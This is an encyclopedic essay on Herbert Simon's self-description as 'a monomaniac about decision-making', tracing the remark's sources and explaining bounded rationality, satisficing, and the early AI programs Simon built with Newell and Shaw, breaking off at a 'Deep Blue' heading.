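# Herbert Simon's remark that he was a monomaniac about decision-making

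## The remark and where it comes from

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American scholar of decision-making who worked in political science, economics, psychology and computer science. He helped found the field of artificial intelligence, and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and later the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. A graduate student once asked him how he had mastered so many fields. Simon replied, "I am a monomaniac. What I am a monomaniac about is decision-making."

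A monomaniac is a person obsessed with a single idea. The student had assumed that Simon had many subjects. Simon rejected that assumption in the first sentence of his answer and named his one subject, decision-making, in the second. The shortened version, "a monomaniac about decision-making", has the same content but loses the wit.

Simon's career spanned several disciplines. He took his doctorate in political science at the University of Chicago in 1943. From 1949 he taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, later Carnegie Mellon University, first in its business school and from 1965 as professor of computer science and psychology, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. He won the Nobel prize in economics for "pioneering research into the decision-making process within economic organizations", according to the Nobel organisation's page *Herbert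 Simon*. American psychologists also gave him their top award. In *A Life of the Mind*, a memorial essay published by the Association for Psychological Science, his colleagues David Klahr and Kenneth Kotovsky remarked that each of his disciplines could claim him as "theirs", and did. Heukelom (2007), in *What Simon Says*, sorted Simon's 684 publications by field and counted 248 in cognitive psychology, 94 on business and organisation, 83 in computer science, 79 (fewer than one in eight) in economics, 73 in political science and 52 in philosophy, with the rest in fields ranging from statistics to biology.

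### The witness

The student was Edward Feigenbaum, who became a leading computer scientist and won the Turing Award himself in 1994. He told the story in *Herbert Simon*, an obituary published in *Science* on 16 March 2001, after Simon's death on 9 February. Feigenbaum recalled being "in awe of his enormous knowledge" and called Simon's answer unforgettable. He added that studies and models of decision-making unify "most of Simon's contributions". That sentence directly follows the quotation and is easy to mistake for part of it, but the judgement is Feigenbaum's.

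Feigenbaum gave no date for the conversation, but two interviews about his early career help narrow it down. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he arrived at Carnegie in 1952 to study electrical engineering, grew restless, and took a course called "Ideas and Social Change" with James March, a young social scientist who was then writing a book on organisations with Simon. March introduced him to Simon, and in his last undergraduate year he joined five graduate students in Simon's class on mathematical models in the social sciences. He began graduate work under Simon in September 1956. By 1959, he told the computer scientist Donald Knuth in the second interview, the Computer History Museum's *Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he was at the National Physical Laboratory in England. If he was a graduate student in the strict sense when he asked his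 question, they spoke between the autumn of 1956 and about 1959.

Simon was in his early forties when he made the remark. He and his collaborator Allen Newell had only just devised their first AI program, and he had more than four decades of work ahead of him, including most of the psychology that dominates Heukelom's count. By Feigenbaum's chronology, Simon was describing roughly the first third of his career, and perhaps his intention for the rest. Readers tend to take the remark as a summary of his whole career, partly because it first appeared in an obituary.

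The story is open to doubt because it rests on Feigenbaum's memory of a private conversation, which he published more than forty years later, when Simon could no longer correct him. But few people were better placed to remember. Feigenbaum told Knuth that graduate study with Simon was "one on one," because Simon thought students could learn course material on their own and treated the doctorate as an apprenticeship in research. The two later wrote together, and Feigenbaum has ten joint publications in Heukelom's table of Simon's co-authors.

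The remark survives only through Feigenbaum, so it would be rash to build an argument on its exact wording. The interviews show him quoting Simon on another occasion. His favourite story is of Simon walking into class in January 1956 and announcing that over Christmas he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine". Feigenbaum gave Simon's sentence to both interviewers in the same words, half a century after the event. That consistency could come from accurate memory or from repetition. He told Knuth that he had used the story in ten papers, that Simon quoted it in his autobiography, and that it happened to be true, adding, "Stories aren't always true." He also made small mistakes in wording. In both interviews he called one of Simon's most famous papers, "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice", a behavioral *theory* of rational choice, although he considered it a founding text of AI.

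He is not the only source for the crucial word, though. Heukelom quotes Simon as writing in 1957 that what looked like "scatteration" in his work was "really close to monomania". Heukelom cites page viii of a 1957 publication, evidently *Models of Man*, the only book from that year in Heukelom's list of Simon's books. It is a collection of Simon's papers, and such a collection can easily seem scattered. Feigenbaum, whose class with Simon had covered much of the same material, remembered differential equations, economic models, models of social behaviour and a last third on random processes. In the fragment Heukelom quotes, Simon does not name the object of his monomania. Heukelom identifies it as "rational decision behavior", based on his reading of Simon's work as a whole.

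This is the best corroboration the remark has. Simon was using the word about himself, in answer to the same puzzle about his range, in the years when Feigenbaum was his graduate student. A sceptic could suggest that Feigenbaum read the line in 1957 and later remembered it as conversation. Even then, only the occasion would be in doubt, since the self-description would still be Simon's. The printed wording, "close to monomania", is milder than in Feigenbaum's story, where Simon calls himself a monomaniac.

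Simon used the word again at the end of his life, in the title of a 2001 article, *On Simulating Simon: His Monomania, and Its Sources in Bounded Rationality*. "Bounded rationality" was his term for rational choice by people with limited knowledge, attention and computing power. In *Simon and Knight*, the management scholar J.-C. Spender (2024) writes of Simon's "self-confessed 'monomania'" and cites a 2001 publication by Simon, without mentioning the obituary. Simon therefore used the word in print at both the beginning and the end of the four decades that Feigenbaum's recollection spans.

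### How the remark spread

Most later versions go back to the obituary. *Minds, Models and Milieux* (2016), a volume of essays edited by Frantz and Marsh for the centenary of Simon's birth, has a foreword by his eldest child, Katherine Simon Frank. She quoted the two sentences and cited the *Science* obituary. She was writing about her father at home, so a family version of the saying would have fit there if she had known one. Her foreword repeats Feigenbaum's testimony but does not independently confirm it.

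Frank, Simon's daughter, also described how he handled his own decisions. He wore the same kind of clothes every day and ate the same breakfast of oatmeal, half a grapefruit and black coffee "to avoid having to make little decisions over and over". When she was nineteen and called from college to ask him what to do about a problem, he listened and said only that he knew she would make a good decision. She was furious, and later grateful. These memories suggest that his interest in decision-making extended to his private life, though they cannot confirm that he said the words Feigenbaum heard.

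*Herbert Simon: A Hedgehog and a Fox*, Frantz and Marsh's opening chapter in the same volume, takes the quotation from Frank's foreword, so its readers get it at third hand. The statistician Cosma Shalizi opens his online notebook page *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* with the quotation, introduces it as Simon's explanation of his range "to a student", and names the obituary as its source. The same impression could arise without the quotation, as the writer Pamela McCorduck's chapter *Herbert Simon* shows. McCorduck was Simon's neighbour in Pittsburgh in the 1970s, talked with him over sherry almost every week, and interviewed him for her history of AI. She wrote in her own words, without any story about a monomaniac, that his interests "circled a central theme", which she described as the question of how people make rational choices.

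### The autobiography

Frank, Frantz and Marsh, and Shalizi all trace the remark to Feigenbaum, and none of them credits Simon's autobiography, *Models of My Life*, published in March 1991. Their agreement doesn't prove that the book contains no such phrase, but it is reason enough to cite the obituary for the remark.

The book certainly contains a passage that seems to contradict the remark outright. On page xviii, in a passage quoted in the blog essay *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), Simon explained that he made "models" plural in the title as "a denial that a life, at least my life, has a central theme". He said there were several themes, some brighter or thicker than others. A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1991) took him at his word and complained that by rejecting a central theme, Simon had robbed his story of vitality.

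Simon qualified the denial almost at once. He wrote that "perhaps clearest" was the theme of the scientist and teacher on a long search for the "truth about human decision making". He added that even that thread was "woven of finer strands": the political scientist, the organisation theorist, the economist, the management scientist, the computer scientist, the psychologist and the philosopher of science. This is close to the list of fields that had puzzled Feigenbaum. Simon treated them all as part of the search for truth about decisions, but insisted that a life has other threads.

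The two statements therefore answer different questions. Feigenbaum had asked about scholarship. Simon's autobiography covered his whole life, and the reviewer noticed how much of it concerned other things, including his unflattering assessment of himself as a parent and his unfulfilled longing for a former student. Simon could have a single research subject and still be right to say that his life had no single theme. He made this distinction himself. One page before the denial, explaining his fondness for the maze as an image of life, he described himself as someone who had "devoted his scientific career to understanding human choice". Much later in the book, on page 88, he referred to the idea that had guided his "whole scientific output". Heukelom, who quotes the phrase, identifies that idea as the individual decision-maker of bounded rationality.

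The passage on page xviii also gives a reason not to take any one self-portrait as final. Simon asked which of the wanderers through his various mazes would step forward if someone called for the real Herbert Simon. He answered that all of them would, because "the 'real' self is an illusion" and people live each hour in a different context. By this reasoning, the Simon who told an admiring student that he was a monomaniac was one of several, speaking in the setting where that description fitted him best.

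### The "narrow swathe"

One more statement by Simon bears directly on Feigenbaum's question, and it gives the reasoning that the quip leaves out. Frantz and Marsh quote it from a 2003 paper by Subrata Dasgupta, a computer scientist who has written on Simon's creativity. They credit it to "Subrata, 2003", using his first name. Dasgupta (2016) cites his own 2003 papers under his surname in *From The Sciences of the Artificial to Cognitive History*, his contribution to the centenary volume. Frantz and Marsh do not say when Simon made the statement or to whom.

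In it, Simon denied that a "Renaissance Mind" is broader than other intelligent minds. He pictured knowledge as a space with many dimensions, divided among the academic disciplines. A narrow strip of that space may lie within one discipline or cut across many, and someone who studies a strip that cuts across many will look like a polymath. Simon counted himself among these people. His own "narrow swathe" was the process by which people solve problems and make decisions, and he added that "almost everything I have done" fell inside it.

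This claim is more careful than the one in the obituary, and it explains what Simon could have meant by calling himself a monomaniac when he had 684 publications. On this view, his work looks broad because of where universities have drawn the boundaries between subjects, and different boundaries would have made him a specialist. "Almost everything" admits exceptions, as Feigenbaum's "most" does. Feigenbaum's version mentions only decision-making, but here Simon also named problem solving and treated the two as parts of a single process. Few people would ordinarily call proving a theorem or finding a chess move a decision, so the claim to a single subject depends on how broadly Simon defined decision-making.

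## What Simon meant by decision-making

Simon used "decision-making" for everything that leads up to the moment when someone settles on an option, including work by people who never meet the person deciding. In everyday use, a decision is only that moment. He set out his view in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), based on his doctoral thesis, and wrote in the book that "decision making is the heart of administration".

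Writers on administration at the time offered general principles, for example that an organisation runs better when its members specialise, or when each manager supervises only a few people. Simon complained that these principles were like proverbs, because almost every one had an equally plausible opposite and the theory gave managers no way to choose between them. He proposed studying choices instead, because managers affect an organisation's work mainly by influencing the choices of the people who carry it out. In a passage quoted in the blog essay *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), he called the construction of an efficient organisation "a problem in social psychology".

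### Values, facts and playgrounds

Simon treated a decision as a conclusion that someone draws from premises. Some are value premises, which state what to aim for, such as "the city should give children somewhere to play." Others are factual premises, which state how things are and what an action would bring about, such as "more children come when an adult supervises." In a 1983 passage that Spender places at the head of his chapter, Simon called the two kinds "should's" and "is's" and argued that we can't begin to reason without some of each. Any attempt to justify them by logic alone relies on further should's and is's, which also have to be assumed.

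According to Spender, Simon insisted that the premise, not the decision, was the basic unit of analysis. This explains how organisations came into his study of decision-making. An engineer choosing which road to resurface gets her budget from the council, her traffic figures from a colleague and her idea of acceptable wear from her training. The organisation has shaped her choice by supplying these premises, even if nobody told her which road to pick. Simon therefore defined communication as any process that passes decision premises from one member of an organisation to another. Authority, training and loyalty also supply premises. An employee accepts a superior's premise without re-examining it, brings others from her training, and adopts the organisation's aims as her own.

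The last of these, loyalty, had interested Simon since he was a student. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he described a study he made in 1934–35 of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the programme was for, and neither seemed to be trying to expand at the other's expense. Yet they argued constantly about how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play. The rule in Simon's economics textbooks was to move money from one activity to the other until the last dollar spent on each brought the same benefit.

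Simon concluded that the officials did not do this because they couldn't. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar of maintenance or supervision produced, and the two men had incompatible ideas of what the product was. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

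Simon called this pattern subgoal identification. When people cannot tell which action best serves a large goal, they judge actions by a smaller goal that they can see being met. Which smaller goal they adopt depends on their knowledge, experience and position, and sometimes on self-interest or a desire for power. In 1958 he and DeWitt Dearborn found the same tendency among business executives who had read a case study of a company. Sales and accounting executives tended to see a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. Simon and Dearborn had obtained the data by luck, and Simon admitted that a handful of such studies left most of the field unexplored.

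Simon never dropped the idea. In a 1993 paper quoted in *Simon on Social Identification* (2016), an excerpt from the centenary volume, he called identification with groups "the major selective mechanism controlling human attention in organizations". Nobody can attend to everything, and belonging to a group determines much of what a person notices. In his Nobel lecture, he described subgoal identification as the visible tip of a very large iceberg, the rest of which was people's general inability to choose as economic theory supposed.

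### What Rational Economic Man has to know

In the obituary, Feigenbaum called the decision-maker in that theory "Rational Economic Man" and summarized Simon's view that no such person exists. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and Simon's Nobel lecture both describe what such a person would need, and Simon objected to each requirement.

| What Rational Economic Man needs | Simon's objection |
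|---|---|
| Knowledge of every option open to him | Options seldom arrive as a complete list. People have to search for them. |
| Knowledge of what each option would lead to, or at least of the probabilities | The world is uncertain, and people can work out only a few of the consequences. |
| Certainty about how much he will value each result | People often discover what they value by experiencing it. |
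| A single consistent scale for comparing all results | Some goods have no common measure, such as the salary, climate and prestige of two jobs. |
| The skill to calculate which option comes out highest | There is no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. |

On the third demand, Simon remarked that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". He illustrated the last demand with chess. He roughly estimated that, from a position in the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each player. People play chess well without examining them all.

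The 1955 paper was theoretical and reported no systematic experiment. Simon said he was drawing on common experience, or "casual empiricism", and he allowed that the unconscious might be better at deciding than the conscious mind. He argued that nobody had shown that people choose in the classical way, so it was reasonable to look for procedures they could actually carry out.

Simon used "bounded rationality" to mean rational choice by a chooser with these limits. According to *Simon and the Sirens* (Daston, 2015), he coined the term in *Models of Man* (1957). In 1955 he was still writing of "limited" and "approximate" rationality. *Administrative Behavior* had described the idea mostly as whatever fell short of omniscience, and in his 1955 and 1956 papers he tried to describe how people choose without it.

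Bounded rationality differs from irrationality. A person whose rationality is bounded has goals, looks for ways to reach them and responds to what she learns. Suppose a woman sells her house for $16,000, unaware that someone would have paid $25,000 a month later. She has made a reasonable choice with the information she had. Taking the lower offer would be irrational if she had both in front of her and wanted only the money. Some economists did not make this distinction. Simon pointed out that Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, called any departure from maximising utility "irrational", so Becker's term covered what Simon called bounded rationality.

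### Good enough

Simon's own example is the sale of a house. In the classical theory, the seller gives every possible price a value and aims for the highest. In the 1955 paper, Simon replaced this scale with two values, satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0). If the seller's minimum is $15,000, every offer at or above that scores 1 and every lower offer scores 0. That minimum is her aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology.

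In the general procedure, the chooser first decides which results would be satisfactory, then looks for an option whose possible results are all satisfactory. If she examines options one at a time, she takes the first that passes. Simon soon called this "satisficing". It requires much less information than maximising, because once the chooser finds an option that passes, she need not learn anything about the rest.

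Chess again shows how much work this saves. Instead of ranking every position on a fine scale, a player can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position, check his opponent's possible replies, and drop the move if any of them prevents the win. When Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a game, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Heuristic search, the method of his first AI programs, is based on the same idea.

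Satisficing also removes the need for a single scale of value. Someone choosing a job can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige, and accept the first job that meets them all, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

There may be no option that meets a person's standards, or too many that do. Simon proposed that people adjust these standards, or aspiration levels, raising them when good options are easy to find and lowering them when they keep failing to find one. People who keep failing can also maintain their standards and widen the search, and Simon described organisms that tend to do this as more persistent. These adjustments make it likely that people will eventually find something acceptable, but they leave the theory somewhat imprecise. Simon acknowledged that when several moves would win a chess game, he could not predict which one a player would choose,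 because he had no theory of the order in which people examine their options.

### A hungry creature in a maze

Simon's 1956 sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", turns from the chooser to the surroundings and considers how little a creature needs to know and calculate to survive. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about bounded rationality.

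The creature lives in a maze of branching paths. Food lies at a small fraction *p* of the branch points, scattered at random, and *d* paths lead on from each point. The creature can see *v* moves ahead and will starve if it goes *H* moves without eating. When hungry, it wanders until it sees food and then heads straight for it.

Each step brings *d*^*v* new branch points into view at the limit of the creature's sight. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *d*^*v* times. The creature needs *v* moves to reach any food that it spots at that distance, so it has only *H* − *v* moves in which to spot some. Its chance of starving is therefore:

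(1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*) × *d*^*v*)

Suppose that one branch point in a thousand has food, that five paths lead on from each point, and that the creature can last 43 moves. If it sees two moves ahead, it inspects 25 new points at each of 41 steps, or 1,025 in all, and its chance of starving is about 36%. If it sees three moves ahead, it inspects 125 new points at each of 40 steps, or 5,000 in all, and the chance falls to 0.7%. Seeing one move further helps far more than doubling the food or the creature's endurance, either of which would cut the 36% only to 12 or 13%.

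A risk of 0.7% is still serious if the creature faces it every time it searches for food, since over a hundred searches it would have about an even chance of starving. If the creature can see four moves ahead instead of three, the risk for each search falls below one in thirty billion.

This creature has no utility function, which would assign a value to every possible result. It does not compare routes or estimate probabilities, yet it does well. It can also meet several needs, such as food and water, by attending to each as it becomes pressing, if the maze allows enough time for all of them. Simon concluded that survival alone is no evidence that an animal, or a person, is optimising.

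The result depends heavily on the maze. If food were ten times rarer, the creature that sees three moves ahead would starve in about 61% of its searches. A simple rule works only where the surroundings suit it, which is why Simon thought a theory of choice had to describe the environment as well as the chooser.

Simon was so pleased with the paper that a year later he turned it into a short story, "The Apple", which he included in his autobiography. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle whose doors lock behind him. A few rooms contain a table set with a meal, which he can see through a line of glass doors. He spends about three hours a day looking for food and ten wandering idly, reading the castle's murals and daydreaming. One day he finds a meal with rye bread, imagines the smell of French bread, and walks on. Before long he wants ripe olives too. The castle has as much food as before,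 but he spends more of his day searching because his aspiration level has risen.

### Is satisficing just optimising with costs?

Economists objected that satisficing may just be optimising with the cost of search included. Searching takes time and money, so a person who stops at a good-enough option may have judged that further search would cost more than it was worth. George Stigler gave this idea its influential form in 1961, using the example of someone buying a second-hand car. The buyer should keep looking until the expected gain from one more look is no greater than its cost.

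Simon knew the argument well, because he had done a similar calculation. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he worked out the best policy for a house seller who sets a minimum price each day. (In his Nobel lecture, he misremembered the appendix as part of the 1956 paper.) Each day, she should refuse any offer below what she could expect to get by waiting and setting the best minimums from then on. She can find these minimums by starting from a final day, on which she is sure of some price, and working backwards. But she needs to know the probability of every offer on every remaining day.

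The core of Simon's reply was that real sellers lack that information. Stigler's buyer must estimate the costs and benefits of further search in a situation that is already too complicated to calculate. The objection preserves optimisation by giving the chooser another problem to optimise. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts until she gets an offer she accepts, "without ever making probability calculations".

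In his Nobel lecture, Simon conceded that a satisficer whose aspirations keep adjusting might, in the long run, make the same choices as someone who optimises with search costs included. The two procedures would still differ, and the difference should matter most when conditions change before aspirations can adjust. The concession therefore applies to stable conditions, whereas Simon thought the classical theory did worst under uncertainty and imperfect competition.

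Milton Friedman defended the classical theory more broadly, arguing that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic so long as its predictions are good enough for the purpose at hand. Simon joked that economists who held this view "believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice". More seriously, he replied that researchers can test a theory of choice directly by watching people decide, second by second if necessary. He also argued that the large-scale facts usually cited for maximisation do not establish it. People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, but Becker had shown that many other decision rules would produce the same pattern, because a higher price changes what people can afford. This argument removes some of the support for the classical theory, though it does not directly support satisficing.

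Simon accepted optimising where people could do it. With three colleagues he devised a rule to help companies schedule production and employment when sales fluctuate. The full problem was too hard to compute, so they assumed all the costs followed a simple quadratic formula, which made the best rule easy to calculate from expected sales. The rule was optimal for the simplified company and, at best, satisfactory for a real one. Simon regarded finding the best solution to a simplified problem as one way of satisficing. The other was to accept a good-enough solution to a more realistic version of the problem.

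### Intelligence, design and choice

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon divided decision-making into three phases. In the first, which he called "intelligence" in the military sense of gathering information, the decision-maker looks for situations that call for a decision. In the second, "design", she finds or invents possible courses of action and works out what they involve. She selects one of them only in the third phase, "choice".

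The classical theory deals almost entirely with the third phase, because it takes the problem and the options as given. In a footnote to the 1955 paper, Simon had already described giving friends and students a puzzle about running a hot-dog stand, in which one of the permitted options could bring either a large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options provided and tried to invent safer ones. In Simon's terms, they had gone back to the design phase, though by the classical theory's standards they were failing to answer the question.

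With all three phases included, decision-making covers much that most people would call noticing, planning or inventing, and some critics have found the term too broad. Simon extended it further in his Nobel lecture, where he linked the quarrel over Milwaukee's playgrounds to psychologists' research on problem representation, which is how people turn a confusing mass of information into a problem they can work on. His example was Isaac Newton, who, if the story is true, saw an apple fall and recognised it as a case of the Earth's attraction.

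## How the study of decisions led to early AI programs

In early 1952, the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, California, hired Simon as a consultant to a laboratory that studied people making decisions under pressure. *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom's (1992) history of Allen Newell's research, describes the laboratory's full-scale mock-up of an air-defence warning station, where a crew followed radar sightings and decided whether to send up planes to investigate. Researchers recorded and analysed the crew's telephone calls to see how the members interacted and reached decisions. In the terms of *Administrative Behavior*, the calls passed decision premises from one person to another.

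Newell, who had dropped out of graduate school in mathematics, worked in the laboratory. He and Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, used an IBM calculator and an ordinary printer to produce the simulated radar maps on paper. They learned from this work that such machines could handle symbols as well as numbers, and Simon learned the same from their program.

According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, a chapter of the *Elgar Companion to Herbert Simon*, Simon learned to program the IBM 701 in the summer of 1954. He and Newell also drove out to watch air exercises that summer, and on the way they talked at length about using a computer to simulate human problem solving, or the decisions of the airmen in the laboratory. Newell still expected to stay in organisational research. He changed his mind one Friday in November, during a talk by Oliver Selfridge about a program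 that recognised patterns, and began designing a program to play chess. In 1955 Simon persuaded him to move to Carnegie for a doctorate. They worked with Shaw by telephone, teletype and travel.

Simon believed that his earlier work explained why he and Newell had seen what a computer could do. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein had sent him a manuscript arguing that scientists often turn their tools into theories, and that the computer had suggested the theory that the mind is a computer. In an email of 30 September 1994, Simon agreed that the computer was crucial, but added that only people already wondering how to describe human beings as information processors could have thought of using it this way. It was "no accident", he wrote, that the first applications came from people "deeply preoccupied with describing the information processing of decision makers". Without the organisation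 studies at Carnegie and the warning-station study at RAND, he expected, he and Newell would have been "just as blind as the engineers and mathematicians".

Simon contrasted their approach with that of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other founders of AI. He granted that they had independently arrived at the idea of modelling symbolic processes on a computer, but said they had "no glimpse of heuristic search" as a way to organise a program. By his account, they started from formal logic and the lambda calculus, a notation for functions devised by the logician Alonzo Church. Logic determines which conclusions follow from given premises, but not which of the countless valid ones is worth drawing next, so a reasoner with limited time has to choose. Simon had spent years studying how administrators make that kind of choice.

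The dates fit Simon's account, but he was writing forty years later about his own priority, and there were other influences. Newell had taken every course that the mathematician George Pólya taught at Stanford, and Pólya's subject was rules of thumb for solving problems. Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace heuristic search to Pólya on Newell's side and to satisficing on Simon's. Laird and Rosenbloom are more cautious about Pólya, because the early papers never cite him. Heuristics also occurred to an engineer, Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program used them a couple of years before Newell and Simon had their own program, as Shrager (2026) points out in *Executable Archaeology*. Samuel wanted a machine that played draughts, whereas Newell and Simon wanted a model of human thinking. A background in decision-making was therefore not necessary for inventing heuristic search, but it helps explain why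 Newell and Simon wanted a program to search as people do.

### The Logic Theorist

Chess proved too hard to start with. In October 1955 the three men turned to geometry, and soon afterwards to logic. Lewis, in *Problem-Solving*, a review of Simon's autobiography, writes that they had realised that perception plays a large part in both chess and geometry and is harder to simulate than any other mental process. Laird and Rosenbloom add the more mundane reason that Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic.

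On 15 December 1955, Simon carried out the planned program's steps by hand and satisfied himself that it would work. He then had his wife, his children and some graduate students each act as one part of the program. Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed out to him that Gaspard de Prony, an engineer in revolutionary France, had divided the calculation of mathematical tables among people in much the same way. Simon, a lifelong student of organisations, replied that he had never thought of the parallel and "was delighted by the thought".

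The theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia* concern statements joined by "not", "or" and "implies", written here as →. They rest on five axioms and on a definition by which "p → q" is short for "not-p or q". The Logic Theorist receives one theorem as its goal, along with the axioms and all the earlier theorems. It may use four kinds of step:

- **Substitution:** put any expression in place of a variable throughout a known theorem.
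- **Replacement:** exchange "p → q" for "not-p or q", or the reverse.
- **Detachment:** from p and p → q, conclude q.
- **Chaining:** from p → q and q → r, conclude p → r.

A program could start from the axioms and apply these steps in every possible way until it produced the theorem. But any expression can replace a variable, so a single axiom has endless versions. Even with only ten options at each step, a ten-step proof would be one of ten billion possible sequences.

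The Logic Theorist avoids most of this work by starting from the goal and using it to select substitutions. It first looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that substitution will turn into the goal. If there is none, it looks for a known theorem of the form "A → goal" and makes A a new subproblem, since proving A would prove the goal by detachment. Chaining also produces subproblems. If the goal is p → r and the program already has p → q, it needs to prove only q → r. It tries to prove each subproblem by substitution and, if that fails, breaks it down further.

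Other rules keep the list of subproblems short. The 1956 version stops adding new ones after about fifty attempts at substitution, and a printed run of a 1963 version shows it rejecting a subproblem identical to one it already had. In their 1956 report *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon contrasted such heuristic methods with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily used. With these heuristics, the program may stop without finding a proof even when one exists.

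The first theorem the program proved on a computer, on 9 August 1956, was number 2.01:

(p → not-p) → not-p

In words, if a statement implies its own falsehood, it is false. The program searches for a match and finds the axiom "(p or p) → p". The right-hand side of the goal is not-p, so the program replaces every p in the axiom with not-p, which gives "(not-p or not-p) → not-p". By the definition of "implies", "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p → not-p". Replacing the first with the second gives the theorem.

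That proof needs no detachment, but the 1963 version uses detachment to prove theorem 2.55, "not-p → ((p or q) → q)". An earlier theorem, 2.53, is "(p or q) → (not-p → q)". Replacing q with "(p or q) → q" throughout 2.53 turns its right-hand side into the goal and its left-hand side into "p or ((p or q) → q)", which is the new subproblem. The search ends there because this is theorem 2.25, which is already available.

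These examples make Simon's broad use of "decision-making" easier to accept. At every point the program has to choose which theorem to try, which subproblem to pursue or when to stop. It also satisfices, accepting the first proof it finds without looking for the shortest. Newell and Simon later wrote that "discovering proofs is not a deductive process", although the finished proof is deductive.

### Thirty-eight theorems out of fifty-two

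Newell and Simon took the Logic Theorist to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, for which McCarthy had coined the name "artificial intelligence", before it fully ran on a computer. The following February, *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) reported results from JOHNNIAC, RAND's computer. The program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. It could always use the book's earlier theorems, including those it had failed to prove. Its inventors explained that its methods could never prove some theorems, such as 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", however long it ran.

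In *Executable Archaeology*, a later paper with the same main title as Shrager's, Moews and Shrager (2026) report running the code published in 1956, which until then only people had carried out. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems. David Moews had to repair it first, because one routine tried to replace a variable with an expression containing that variable and so never stopped. The original code could also report that it had found a proof but could not print it. The 1963 version, written for teaching, proved 33 theorems correctly and produced two more proofs with doubtful or invalid steps. The 1957 paper did not state its time and memory limits, so the difference between its 38 proofs and the 40 in the rerun means little. The rerun shows that the design Simon tested on his family was sound, apart from some bugs.

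For theorem 2.85, which comes after the first 52, the program found a shorter proof than the one in *Principia*. Newell, Shaw and Simon listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author of their paper on the proof, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected. Simon wrote to Russell, who answered that he was delighted by this example of "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me". Lewis, who worked on the edition of Russell's papers, detected a sardonic tone in the replies that Simon apparently missed, though accounts of the episode often take Russell's delight at face value.

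### Means-ends analysis

Simon and his colleagues wanted to explain how people solve problems, as well as produce proofs. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) argued that a theory of problem solving should predict how well a person will do on a given task and explain which processes the person uses. A program could be such a theory, because anyone could run it and compare its steps with a person's. Simon's team asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems and found that the Logic Theorist did not match them well enough. People were more goal-directed than the program. They compared what they had with what they wanted and chose a step that would bring the two closer.

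Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis and made it the core of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they began with Shaw in 1957. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe the Logic Theorist as already working this way, but the method came out of the later comparisons with people. GPS was also the first program to separate its problem-solving method from its description of a particular task, so the same method could be used for many tasks.

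Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate the method with a journey from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The most important difference between the traveller's situation and her goal is the distance, which is more than 2,000 miles. A flight reduces that difference best, so GPS selects it without first checking whether she can board a plane. She can't, because she is not at the airport and has no ticket. GPS treats each obstacle as a subproblem and applies the same method to it. The airport is only a few miles away, so she might take a cab there. Once the program has removed the obstacles, it returns to the flight.

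GPS could also neglect a larger goal while pursuing a smaller one, much as the Milwaukee playground officials had. Newell and Simon saw it go deeper and deeper into a subproblem because the part of the program at work had no information about the wider task. People did better by sketching a rough plan first and filling in details such as tickets later. Newell and Simon built a planning version that solved an outline of the problem first, but it never matched the way people switched back and forth between outline and detail.

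A programmer also had to tell GPS what the possible situations and actions were. In terms of Simon's three phases, GPS could search for a course of action, but it could not detect a problem or decide how to represent it. Simon returned to representation in the 1970s with the program UNDERSTAND. Means-ends analysis became a standard technique in AI planning systems.

### A good enough chess move

Newell, Shaw and Simon returned to chess in 1957 and 1958 and wrote a program called NSS, after their initials. It was meant to choose moves as people do, by pursuing goals and examining a few continuations, whereas most other chess programmers of the time wanted a strong player. *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Gobet's obituary for a computer-games journal, lists satisficing and the adjustment of expectations among the ideas that Simon used the program to define precisely. Like the house seller with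 her minimum price, NSS accepted a move that was good enough, without establishing that it was the best.

NSS never played very well. Simon had more success with MATER, which he wrote with his son Peter and George Baylor for the narrower task of finding forced checkmates. Rules such as "keep giving check" and "prefer moves that leave the opponent few replies" let it solve fairly complex combinations while examining very few positions.

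### Deep Blue

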